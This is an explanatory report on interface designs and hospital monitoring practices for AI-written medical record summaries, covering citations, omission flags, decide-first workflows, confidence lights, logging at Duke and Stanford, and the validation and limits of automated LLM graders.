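A citation lets the reader open the passage behind a statement. If Mrs Pritchard's physician clicked on "She has had ulcers before" and found no source, or a note that did not mention earlier ulcers, the physician would have good reason to distrust the sentence.

Some tools link statements to their sources as they write. MedAgentBrief's model tags each statement with its source note, and Duke's Scout adds an "evidence card", which according to Gao and colleagues displays the text the model used. Other tools look for the source afterwards. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool in which clicking on any summary sentence opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. To find the match, the software turns each sentence into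 a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar the summary sentence is to every sentence in the note. It cites the closest match and counts it as "verified" if the similarity is 0.70 or more.

The tool uses a similarity threshold, which sentences with opposite meanings could well pass. For example, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient does not have pneumonia" differ by only a few words. The tool also links each summary sentence to a single source sentence, so a reader who checks a statement based on three sentences sees only part of its support.

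A stricter method has the model attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim, so that ordinary software can check whether those words appear in the record. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed such a check, but three smaller models failed to attach an exact quotation to more than 40% of their claims. A hospital that picks a small model to save money might lose much of the benefit. Even a genuine quotation may not support its claim, as when the quotation "possibly early pneumonia" is attached to the claim "She also had pneumonia".

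The clearest evidence that links between a summary and its source help people notice errors comes from lay readers. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) showed 20 people medical notes beside summaries written by GPT-4. For half of the questions, readers could hover over a phrase in the summary to highlight the matching passage in the note. When the summary contained a fabrication or contradicted the note, they answered 12.5% of questions correctly without the links and 70% with them. When experts had corrected the summary beforehand, the links made a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance.

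That is a very large improvement, but the notes were only about 300 words long, and each question pointed the reader to the part of the summary that was wrong, which physicians wouldn't have in practice. Experts also reviewed 159 of the links and found that 129 were completely correct, 12 were wrong, and the other 18 slightly distorted the source.

Studies of clinicians have mostly not measured whether these designs help them catch errors. The 46 clinicians who tried the click-to-inspect tool gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but Parambath and colleagues did not measure whether they caught more errors. All three authors hold equity in the company that developed the tool. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who often relied on linked summaries of heart failure patients reviewed charts faster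 with no loss of accuracy, but they may have differed in other ways from colleagues who relied on the summaries less.

Citations are less useful for catching errors that come from the record itself. Gao and colleagues had people check 187 claims from Scout about five patients. None was entirely made up, but some relied on old information that a later note contradicted.

Omissions are even harder to check, because a fact missing from the summary has no sentence to click on. *Traceable Text* includes a partial remedy. When the reader holds down a key, the software highlights every passage in the note that the summary covers, leaving the omitted text unhighlighted. If the summary left out "No more naproxen", that line would stand out in four short notes. In a chart of several thousand words, nearly everything would be unhighlighted, because even a good summary has to leave most things out.

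### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can make people trust an answer without checking it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 members of the public asked ChatGPT their own questions through a website. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with random ones from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random.

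Participants checked a citation for just under 10% of answers (193 of 1,976), although they only had to move the mouse over a number to see a web address. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, perhaps because they already doubted those answers.

Clinicians have more at stake and may check more often. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for them, although a hospital could count the clicks in its own logs. Clinicians who tried the click-to-inspect tool said they wanted to check statements that were important or unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it won't catch an error that looks ordinary. For example, they might not check the incorrect statement "She also had pneumonia", because pneumonia is not surprising in a 72-year-old hospital patient and is not relevant to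 her knees.

### Flags for missing or unsupported facts

Citations in a summary cannot show what the summary left out, so some researchers use a second AI model to look for omissions and show them to the clinician. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts red flags on sentences in a finished summary that the record does not seem to support, and blue flags on sentences in the record that seem important and are probably missing from the summary.

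For the blue flags, the second model rates every sentence in the record on its importance and on whether the summary covers it. It does this five times and averages the ratings. A sentence gets a flag if both its importance and its likelihood of being missing are above set thresholds. The researchers choose these thresholds using sample documents whose omissions are already labelled. For each document, they calculate the share of omissions that the flags would miss:

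L = omissions without a flag / all omissions

They then pick thresholds that keep the average of L at or below a target, which was 15% in the main tests, with 95% confidence. This lets a hospital decide how many missed omissions it will accept, whereas most error detectors come with an arbitrary cutoff. However, the guarantee applies to the average over similar documents, not to each patient. Between 56% and 94% of long documents still had at least one unflagged omission.

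The larger problem is the amount of text to read. The system flagged 29% of the sentences in visit transcripts and 66% of those in one hospital's discharge records, or about 236 sentences per patient. Reading all of those would save a physician little effort compared with reading the chart.

Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. In each review, they highlighted important facts missing from a summary and then edited it. Without the flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With the flags, the clinician or the software identified 79.0%. A review took just over 11 minutes with or without the flags.

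The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% of omissions when they had the flags, an improvement that could be due to chance in such a small study. They highlighted only about half of the omissions that CARE flagged. Editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without the flags, according to an automated count. Clinicians also edited fabricated sentences at similar rates whether or not those sentences had a red flag. The flags showed clinicians more errors, but the study provides little evidence that the final summaries improved.

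A short ranked list of likely omissions would take less time to read. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested one with 25 AI-written hospital courses. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most likely omissions for each course. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of the suggestions clinically meaningful, and both considered 28.4% meaningful. Even the lower figure is well above the predictive value of the sepsis alerts at Tufts, so clinicians might keep reading such a list. But the two clinicians often disagreed about which omissions mattered, and a physician in a hurry may also disagree with the list.

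Red flags can also be wrong. In Duke's check of Scout, an automated grader marked 17 of the 187 claims as unsupported, but the patients' charts supported 11 of those 17. If two in three warnings are wrong, clinicians could start to ignore them, as they do drug interaction warnings. In early 2026, Penn Medicine was testing a second AI check in its own chart tool, Chart Hero, according to *Penn Medicine develops AI tool to streamline EHR data retrieval* in Becker's Hospital Review.

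### Showing what the software has read

A summary may also omit information because the model never received the record, and a flag based on the same records will not reveal the omission. The simplest remedy is to tell the clinician what the model received. Stanford's ChatEHR, a chat tool inside the EHR, has users choose the data sources and time range before they ask anything. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers added these choices after pilot feedback.

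A physician who picks "notes, past 12 months" knows that the answer will not include a drug reaction from ten years ago. But she has to guess in advance where the important facts are. If Mrs Pritchard's physician selects only local notes, she causes the omission herself. It might be better for the software to choose the records by default and display what it left out. For example, a tool with a limit like UCLA's could show that it had read the latest 30 of 212 notes.

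A summary can be inaccurate even when its sources are known. An automated check of ChatEHR's summaries estimated 0.73 fabrications and 1.60 contradictions of the record per summary. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, recommends that summaries identify their source documents and dates and separate documented facts from the AI's interpretation. This advice is sensible and takes a line or two of screen space to follow, but the review cites no test of whether it helps clinicians catch errors.

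### Who gives an opinion first

The order in which information appears on screen can also affect how clinicians use it. A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis first may settle on it too early, so some designs make physicians record their own diagnosis before showing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI.

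Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether physicians should see an AI's answers before or after giving their own. The trial involved 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. In one group, 27 physicians read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its reply. The software could also show where the physician and the AI agreed and comment on each diagnosis.

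Blinded graders scored the answers:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI's reply | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with either order than with ordinary sources. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

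This result is only weak evidence against making physicians commit first, because committing first is meant to protect against bad advice and the trial included too little of it to test that. The researchers did not plant errors, and the AI's advice was usually good. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than physicians without it, so a physician who simply copied it would have done well.

The evidence suggests that answering before seeing the AI's output only partly protects clinicians from relying on it too much. In one group of physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's reply. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also recorded a judgement of each mammogram before seeing the AI's. Some changed their rating because the AI had detected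 something they had missed, and about as many because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

The physician's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases in which the physician answered first and 29 in which the AI did. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the physician-first cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases, even though the software had instructions to disregard the physician's answer. A physician who sees her own ideas repeated may mistake this for independent agreement. Developers could avoid the problem by having the model generate its answer before it receives hers, and hiding that answer until she has finished.

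Physicians who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's answer first. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute or so may be reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but it is a lot for a physician who has only a few minutes before an appointment.

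Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's output is also hard with summaries, because a physician cannot write her own without reading the chart. She could instead write down one question before opening the summary, such as "Has anything changed about her painkillers?" A summary that did not mention painkillers would then look incomplete. Nobody appears to have tested this. Committing first is easier with triage flags, because a nurse could read a patient's message and rate its urgency before the software shows its label.

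### Warning signals

In the first Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores despite their training. General warnings may not be enough, perhaps because they apply equally to good and bad advice. William Small, who led the NYU study of hospital courses, told Becker's Hospital Review that users need to know what types of errors AI makes and how convincing it can be.

In a second trial from Lahore, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning that varied from case to case. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups. Both groups evaluated six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, followed by a percentage and a coloured light for the advice on each case.

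According to the registry record for Qazi and colleagues' trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the software averaged the three ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange if it was anywhere in between or equal to ChatGPT's usual accuracy.

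Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the true effect could be quite small (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the 14-point difference between flawed and error-free advice in the first trial, though the two trials used different models and are not directly comparable. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the coloured light, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

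This is the most direct evidence that something on the screen can make physicians less likely to follow bad advice. It may not fully apply to errors that AI makes by itself, because the researchers inserted these errors on purpose, and such errors may be easier for another model to detect than mistakes it would have made too. One of the three raters was also the model that gave the advice. Different models often share mistakes, as they did in the triage study by Srirag and colleagues, so all three raters could easily approve the same mistake.

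When the rating is wrong, the light may do more harm than good. Suppose that physicians with no light catch 50% of wrong advice. With the light, they catch 90% of wrong advice marked red, but only 20% of the rest because they relax when there is no red light. If s is the share of wrong advice that the light marks red, the overall share they catch is:

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, physicians catch 69% of wrong advice if the light marks 70% of it red, but only 41% if the light marks 30%. The light helps only if it marks more than about 43% of wrong advice red. Below that, physicians catch less than they would with no light. A hospital could measure the real numbers by planting errors and comparing clinicians with and without the light.

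Reserving green for complete confidence makes false reassurance less likely, but most good advice may then appear as orange, and clinicians may learn to ignore the light if it is nearly always orange. Penda's AI Consult used green more freely, and many visits with a green tick still contained treatment errors.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the AI's reasons along with its answer. Experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that visual or written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

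One likely reason is that a language model can write a good argument for a wrong answer. The explanation can also be the part that is wrong, like the invented reason for a higher metformin dose in one AI summary.

Explanations help more when the reader can check them against something on the same screen. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one physician saw AI output stating that a patient had a fever and noticed that the case description gave a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), which is below the usual cutoff. For a triage flag on Mrs Pritchard's chat, "reported black stools since Sunday" is a more useful explanation than "symptom pattern suggests raised risk" because her physician can confirm it in the transcript in seconds.

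Showing reasons against the AI's answer may also help. The customised software in the Everett trial commented on the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and physicians improved with it. In an earlier study with the same cases, physicians who used the standard version of GPT-4 did not improve significantly. However, fewer of them had used such tools before. The customised software also failed to include its comparison in 10% of the cases where the physician had answered first.

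### Exact wording for doses and allergies

A model that rewrites a medication list can change a dose or drop an allergy, and either error can be dangerous even if the rest of the summary is good. Software can avoid this by copying drug names, doses and allergies from the record without passing them through the model. Physicians then don't need to check whether the AI altered these entries, though they still have to judge whether the entries are right.

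In *Development of a digital tool to support overview in complex patient cases*, clinicians responded better to summaries written by people than to passages copied from the notes, and they wanted as little text as possible. Because copied text also takes up space, it makes sense to reserve it for items where one wrong word or number could hurt someone.

Exact copying also preserves old mistakes. If nobody at the clinic has updated Mrs Pritchard's medication list since her hospital stay, it will still include naproxen. Seeing the drug and its dose in an official-looking box could make her physician more likely to renew it. The list is much more useful if the software shows the hospital's instruction next to it.

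### Labels, required edits and attestations

A colour or label on AI text lets readers know that it may need checking. This probably has a modest effect on the first reader, since the Pakistani physicians already knew that their advice came from ChatGPT. The label may matter more later, when a clinician has pasted an AI sentence into her own note and a colleague, or another AI model, treats it as something she observed. It can help then only if it stays with the text after the sentence is copied and the note is signed.

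Too many marks can make a page unpleasant to read. Clinicians who tried the click-to-inspect tool liked that it had no permanent citation marks or confidence scores. A faint background colour for AI text might be a reasonable compromise.

Some designs try to make clinicians pay attention by requiring them to edit a draft before signing it, or to attest to its accuracy with a statement such as "I have reviewed this draft and confirm that it is accurate." Both record that the clinician acted, but neither requires the clinician to look at the source. An edit requirement would have allowed many of the faulty replies in the study by Biro and colleagues. A general attestation takes one click and doesn't show how long the clinician spent on the draft.

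A specific question is harder to answer without thinking. Before Mrs Pritchard's physician closes her summary, the software could show the hospital's instruction and ask whether to stop naproxen, continue it or decide later. This is in effect an interruptive alert, and clinicians will click through it if it appears too often, so it should be limited to a few dangerous conflicts in the record. There is little direct evidence on any of these three measures, so a hospital should test any of them with planted errors before adopting it.

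### Shorter drafts

Checking even a short draft in full takes a long time. Kambhamettu and colleagues had medical experts check and correct 150-word summaries of notes about 300 words long, along with the summaries' links. Each summary typically took 10 to 25 minutes. A draft with half as many statements should take much less time to check.

But shorter drafts leave out more. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026) describes an online discussion that began when a rehabilitation clinician received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the drugs the patient had started. The clinician already had that list and needed the reasons for an unusual combination of painkillers and for the dose of an anticonvulsant, which the summary didn't give.

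A fixed set of questions can keep a draft short without hiding missing information. The heart failure summaries described above used a standard list of items that matter for the disease. When the software has no answer, it can write a line that is quick to read, such as "Reason for anticonvulsant: not found". g-AMIE's notes use "N/A" in the same way.

### A redesigned screen for Mrs Pritchard

Several of these designs could fit on one screen. The table shows what Mrs Pritchard's physician might see before the appointment, based on the notes from her four days in hospital.

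| Part of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Records read | Clinic notes from the past two years, the clinic's medication list, and the other hospital's notes |
| Records not read | The other hospital's laboratory results, and last night's chat |
| Medicines, copied exactly | Clinic list: apixaban, naproxen, iron. Hospital, Thursday: "No more naproxen." |
| Summary, with a link for each sentence | Bleeding stomach ulcer, treated by endoscopy. Pneumonia. Earlier ulcers (no source found). |
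| Possibly missing from the summary | "Family physician to follow up biopsy result." "Repeat X-ray clear." "Apixaban on hold." |
| Decision needed | Naproxen: stop, continue or decide later |

The naproxen warning is now hard to miss, because it appears beside the drug and the physician has to respond to it. The label on "Earlier ulcers" exposes the fabrication, and the list of possible omissions includes the biopsy. The physician is less certain to notice that the summary overstated the pneumonia. She may realise it if she opens the link, which leads to "possibly early pneumonia" in Monday's note. Otherwise, she might still notice the clear X-ray in the row below. The third suggestion, about apixaban, is out of date, since the hospital told Mrs Pritchard to restart it after she went home. A physician who read it in a hurry might think Mrs Pritchard was still off the drug.

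The screen tells the physician where to look, but she has to open the laboratory results and the chat to learn that Mrs Pritchard's blood count has fallen and that Mrs Pritchard has had black stools since Sunday. The software cannot list a record as unread if it has not detected that the record exists. Because the screen shows only the top three possible omissions, an important fact ranked fourth would also stay hidden, and a physician who had dealt with the first three might assume that there were no more.

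The screen also would not help if the notes were incomplete. Suppose the hospital doctor told Mrs Pritchard to stop naproxen but never wrote it down. The software would find no conflict, the medication list would look correct, and the physician would see no question about naproxen. Mrs Pritchard may also be buying naproxen over the counter, in which case her physician will find out only by asking what she takes for her knees.

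## Testing and monitoring after a tool goes live

A screen like the one for Mrs Pritchard can help her physician catch errors in one summary, but the physician still won't know how often the software makes the same errors for other patients. Suppose it swaps the dates of two drug changes in one summary in 500. In a hospital where 200 physicians each read ten summaries a day, this error will occur about four times a day, but each physician will come across it only about once in ten weeks. A physician who notices it will probably correct the dates and move on, because one error in ten weeks gives her no reason to suspect a pattern.

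Random checks are a slow way to find a fault that appears in 1 of every 500 summaries. Reviewers would need to check about 1,500 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a hospital already suspects that the fault affects patients with two recent drug changes, it can search for those patients' past summaries instead, as long as it has kept them.

### What a hospital needs to log

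For each output, the log should contain the prompt, the model version, the records the software read, the text the clinician saw, and what the clinician did with it. Staff need the model version to tell whether a fault began with an update. They need the list of records to tell whether the model overlooked a fact or never received it, as happened with the medication data at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital, and the original text to see what the clinician changed.

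Duke Health's log for Scout, its tool for searching patients' records, links each task to one user, one patient, one response and one set of citations (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). If Duke discovers a fault in a saved prompt, staff can look up everyone who used that prompt. A security review found that Duke needed a way to verify the log independently, so Duke now sends a copy of the prompts and responses to a separate protected system.

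Hospitals should also record whether clinicians open the sources. Shah and colleagues, who built Stanford's ChatEHR, recommend this because they expect people to check less as they get used to AI text. A steep fall in the number of sources opened would be an early warning of this, although opening a source doesn't prove that someone read it carefully.

### How Duke expanded access to Scout

Duke began with a trial and a limited launch of Scout in September 2025, then opened it to 8,306 physicians and other eligible clinicians in July 2026. Clinicians had to complete an online course before using it, which took about 11 minutes on average. By 6 August, 2,671 had finished the course, and 78% of those had used Scout. These figures don't show whether the course made anyone check more carefully. Jeffrey Ferranti, Duke's chief digital officer, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health's answer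 to EHR information overload* that the treating clinician has to validate what Scout provides.

Over 11 months, 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks in Scout, or about 31 each. If one answer in 500 had contained a particular fault, about 160 answers would have been faulty, but a user who ran 31 tasks would have had a 94% chance of never seeing one. The most intensive fifth of users ran 59% of the tasks. A random sample of tasks would mostly show how Scout works for those users, so an audit should include extra tasks from occasional users and small specialties.

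Duke could not have tested every request in advance, because users wrote 46,485 different prompts. It focuses its approval process on prompts that people save for reuse, and requires more evidence for a prompt as more people use it.

| Stage | Users | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output |
| Trial | About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases |
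| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 runs evaluated, including for safety; teaching material; results sent to Duke's innovation institute |
| Approved for all of Duke | Everyone eligible for that use | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by an AI grader |

By the end of the study, only two of the 752 saved prompts had completed approval for the whole health system. This low number is less concerning because many saved prompts suit one person's work and may never need wider approval. But saved prompts accounted for only 19% of tasks, and for most of the rest, the main safeguard was the user's own check.

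Yeh and colleagues argue that logging matters more than restricting who can write prompts, because restrictions led people to keep prompts in personal documents that Duke could not oversee. This seems right, although logs help only if someone reviews them.

The early tests can catch common faults but not rare ones. With five cases, a success rate above 85% requires all five to succeed, and a prompt that fails one time in five would still pass about a third of the time. Even after 30 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Monitoring therefore has to continue after approval, as it does in Duke's last stage.

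### Two defects and their corrections

In April 2026, clinicians testing a Scout prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses written in sentences and added them up wrongly. In an invented example, a note reads "two 5 mg tablets, 10 mg in total", and the model counts the total as another dose and reports 20 mg. The wrong doses looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot them.

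Duke changed the prompt so that Scout would copy medication information word for word and not calculate doses. By June, it had added the same rule to the saved version of the prompt and then to the standing instructions for every Scout task. The faulty test outputs never entered a patient's chart, but hundreds of other people already had access to Scout and could ask it about medications before the rule reached them. Duke could search the log for earlier answers with dose totals and check whether any were wrong. Because a model does not always follow instructions, Duke could also use ordinary software to check that each dose in an answer appears in the record.

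The second defect was in the software around the model. Scout uses a subagent, a component that searches the record and returns evidence for the answer. While testing Scout in May, Duke found that in rare cases the subagent could fail partway through and leave Scout with no evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, after the subagent's turn, so it could in principle have produced an unsupported answer. Duke moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer and added two automatic tests. Before each new version goes live, these tests must confirm that Scout cannot answer without evidence.

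After this defect, Duke built an error report form into Scout because informal channels had become too slow as use grew. Yeh and colleagues do not have a complete record of incidents, so the two defects are useful examples but not a measure of how often Scout went wrong.

Changes made to save money can also affect quality. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the one-click option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year limit, partly because searching the whole history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the past 30 days. In May, 32% of tasks had used the old option. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand, but some who accept the new limit could miss an old drug reaction. Duke could check for this by comparing omissions before and after the change.

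### Monitoring at Stanford and testing in London

Stanford monitors ChatEHR in two ways, depending on whether the task is fixed. ChatEHR has seven automations, each of which runs the same instructions on many patients, for example to find people who may be suitable for hospice care. Stanford tests each new automation on a set of cases that clinicians have labeled with the right answers, and repeats the test whenever it changes the model. It also retrieves some of the test patients' data again to check whether the EHR has stopped supplying part of the record.

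The chat tool has no fixed task, so Stanford cannot prepare the right answers in advance. Instead, Stanford sorts logged questions by type and examines the common ones more closely. Between September and December 2025, it sampled 10% of conversations, which contained 719 summaries, and used an automated grader to look for unsupported claims. The grader found an average of 2.33 per summary, compared with 2.49 in the earlier pilot. Many of these findings may have been mistaken, but if the grader made mistakes equally often in both periods, the similar averages suggest that summaries did not get much worse after Stanford opened the tool to about 7,000 clinicians.

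Manual review in the pilot found that the recurring errors were mostly of four kinds. Summaries put events in the wrong order, mixed up numbers, credited an action to the wrong person, or misstated the overall plan, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. A clinician who saw one of these errors might think it was a chance mistake, but staff who can see that the tool often gets dates wrong know where to start fixing it.

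A good result on one task is also weak evidence that an AI will do well on another. In Stanford's earlier pilots, two-thirds of the AI's patient histories for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one-eighth of its shift summaries for nurses were.

The evaluation at Guy's and St Thomas' was much smaller and took place before launch. Ahmad and colleagues, who work for Careology, the company that makes the cancer app, had 19 clinicians and care staff compare summaries with the data patients had entered. Separately, a model from Mistral graded 103 summaries written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers then examined the 23 summaries that scored below the maximum for faithfulness to the data.

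Some of these summaries contained wrong dates or values, or stated that a symptom had improved without enough evidence. Others only broke an instruction to name the patient in every sentence. In one published example, the grader marked down a summary for giving the date of an assessment as 21 November when the record said 21 November 2025. Ahmad and colleagues list this as an error about time, but the grader seems to have made the mistake.

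Careology revised its prompt, began showing the source data with each summary, and planned another test with clinicians. Having people go through the patient's data is a strong check on each summary. But a sample of 103 summaries would have only about a 19% chance of including a fault that occurs in one summary in 500. A test before launch also cannot detect problems that arise later. Stanford's regular samples are better suited to finding those problems, and Duke's log is better suited to tracing who received a faulty answer.

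### How an automated grader works

Duke, Stanford and Careology all used automated graders because people cannot read every output. A typical grader for summaries works as follows:

1. Experts write a rubric. PDSQI-9, the rating form that Croxford and colleagues developed, covers whether a summary cites its sources and is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct and well synthesised. Each of these gets a score from 1 to 5. A ninth item asks whether the language is stigmatising.
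2. The software gives the grader the rubric and the source record, along with the specialty of the clinician who will read the summary.
3. It adds the summary.
4. The grader returns a score for each item. Mrs Pritchard's summary should lose points on accuracy for the invented earlier ulcers, and on thoroughness for the missing naproxen warning.
5. Clinicians audit some of the scores against the record. They need to include summaries with high scores, because otherwise they will not find the errors that the grader missed.

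A physician cannot tell from a thoroughness score of 2 that the missing fact is naproxen. The graders at Duke and Stanford give more specific results because they check a summary piece by piece. Stanford's software divides the summary and the record into 500-character passages. For each summary passage, it retrieves up to 200 of the most similar passages from the record, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether they support it. This method identifies doubtful statements but, like the check in MedAgentBrief, does little to find omissions.

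To count omissions, a grader needs a list of facts that the summary should contain. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends taking these facts from a reference summary and comparing the AI's summary with them. This works well for a fixed set of test cases but is much less practical for daily monitoring, because someone has to write or approve each reference summary.

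### The validation and release of the PDSQI-9 grader

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could apply PDSQI-9 in place of physicians. They used 200 AI summaries that seven physicians had already rated, each covering a patient's earlier visits at UW Health in Wisconsin. They developed the graders on 160 of the summaries and kept the other 40 for the final test.

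The best grader was OpenAI's o3-mini, with five example ratings in its prompt. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854). In the original study of the form, the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.867. The grader took 22 seconds per summary and cost about 5 cents, while a physician took about 10 minutes.

These results support using the grader to monitor large numbers of summaries, but they are less reassuring about any single score. Croxford and colleagues compared the median of seven grader runs with the median of the physicians' ratings, which reduces the effect of odd scores in either group. A hospital that runs the grader only once may see weaker agreement. Their measure also does not penalise a grader for being too generous by the same amount every time, and o3-mini typically matched the physicians' score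 or exceeded it by one point. If a hospital reviews only summaries that score below 3, a summary that physicians would have given a 2 could get a 3 from the grader and not be reviewed.

Each hospital should also compare the grader's scores with its own clinicians' scores before relying on it. All 200 summaries came from one health system, and agreement was lower, at 0.710, when the researchers tried a different rubric on 31 summaries of patients' problems from another hospital's records.

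UW Health announced on 25 November 2026 that any health system could now use the grader for free, whether or not it uses Epic's software. According to WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), the grader is in Epic's open-source repository. It flags poor summaries but does not correct them. UW Health uses it both to test summary tools before release and to monitor summaries and draft notes in its EHR. Epic helped build and test the grader and has added PDSQI-9 to its own evaluation tools. It is useful for a vendor to help hospitals check its products, but a hospital should not rely on the vendor's grader as the only check on the vendor's summaries.

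### When the grader is wrong

Duke's check of Scout shows why the human audit is necessary, since 11 of the 17 claims the grader flagged had support in the chart. Gao and colleagues found that in several of these cases the grader had missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. In others, it treated a fair rewording as an inaccuracy or flagged the omission of facts that were irrelevant to the question.

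The grader correctly flagged six claims. Two of these were true but lacked a proper citation, and most of the others used outdated information or put symptoms in the wrong category. Reporting the grader's raw count as Scout's error rate would therefore have made Scout look far worse than it was. Duke now has people confirm the grader's findings before reporting them as fact.

The grader's approvals were more reliable. People checked five answers and confirmed all 170 claims the grader had approved in them. That sample is too small to be very reassuring, because finding no errors in 170 claims is compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.8%. Answers in this sample averaged 34 approved claims, so that rate would mean roughly three missed errors in every five answers.

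Checking every flag would also take a lot of time. The grader produced 51 flags for 70 answers in the Scout trial. At the same rate, the 80,465 tasks that users later ran would have produced nearly 59,000 flags. One person spending two minutes on each would need about a year of full-time work to check them. Duke would do better to check a random sample of flags, a random sample of approvals, and every flag about a dangerous drug.

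### Errors that the model and its grader share

A model used to grade summaries is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. If the first model picks up "possible early pneumonia" from Monday's note but misses Wednesday's clear X-ray, a similar grader may do the same and approve the summary. If neither model receives the other hospital's letter warning against naproxen, the grader cannot detect that the warning is missing from the summary.

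Duke's grader and Scout both ran on OpenAI models, so they may have shared some weaknesses. Careology used a grader from another company, which was probably safer, though the triage study by Srirag and colleagues suggests that this is not a complete safeguard.

Croxford and colleagues tested for the related problem of a model favouring its own writing. They found no sign of it in their graders' agreement with physicians, and GPT-4o often graded its own summaries more harshly than Mixtral, a model from Mistral, did. However, even a strict grader can miss an error that it would have made itself.

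Adding more copies of the same grader may not help. In one example from the same study, two o3-mini graders discussed a summary and agreed on full marks for organisation, while the physicians' median score was 3. A single o3-mini grader also gave it a 3, marking it down for a statement placed at the wrong time.

Shared errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors as developers fix what the grader finds. Suppose a set of summaries contains 60 random slips and 40 errors that both models tend to make. The grader catches 90% of the slips and 10% of the shared errors, or 58 in total. Fixing those leaves 6 slips and 36 shared errors. The next time, the grader finds only about 9 errors, so flags have fallen by 84% while errors have fallen by only 58%. A hospital can detect this gap by having clinicians check summaries that the grader passed, or by adding known errors to summaries and counting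 how many the grader finds.

### What the usual measures can show

Hospitals also monitor AI tools by measuring how clinicians respond to them. These figures are easy to collect, but most are hard to interpret.

The acceptance rate is the share of drafts or suggestions that clinicians use or agree with. In 81% of their responses to Stanford's hospice automation, clinicians agreed that the patient might be suitable, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed went on to inpatient hospice care. Clinicians may agree with a suggestion but have good reasons not to act on it, or they may agree without much thought. The right rate also depends on the tool. Another Stanford automation looks for infections after surgery. It is designed to flag many patients so that it misses few infections, and Stanford expects reviewers to confirm only about 10% of its flags.

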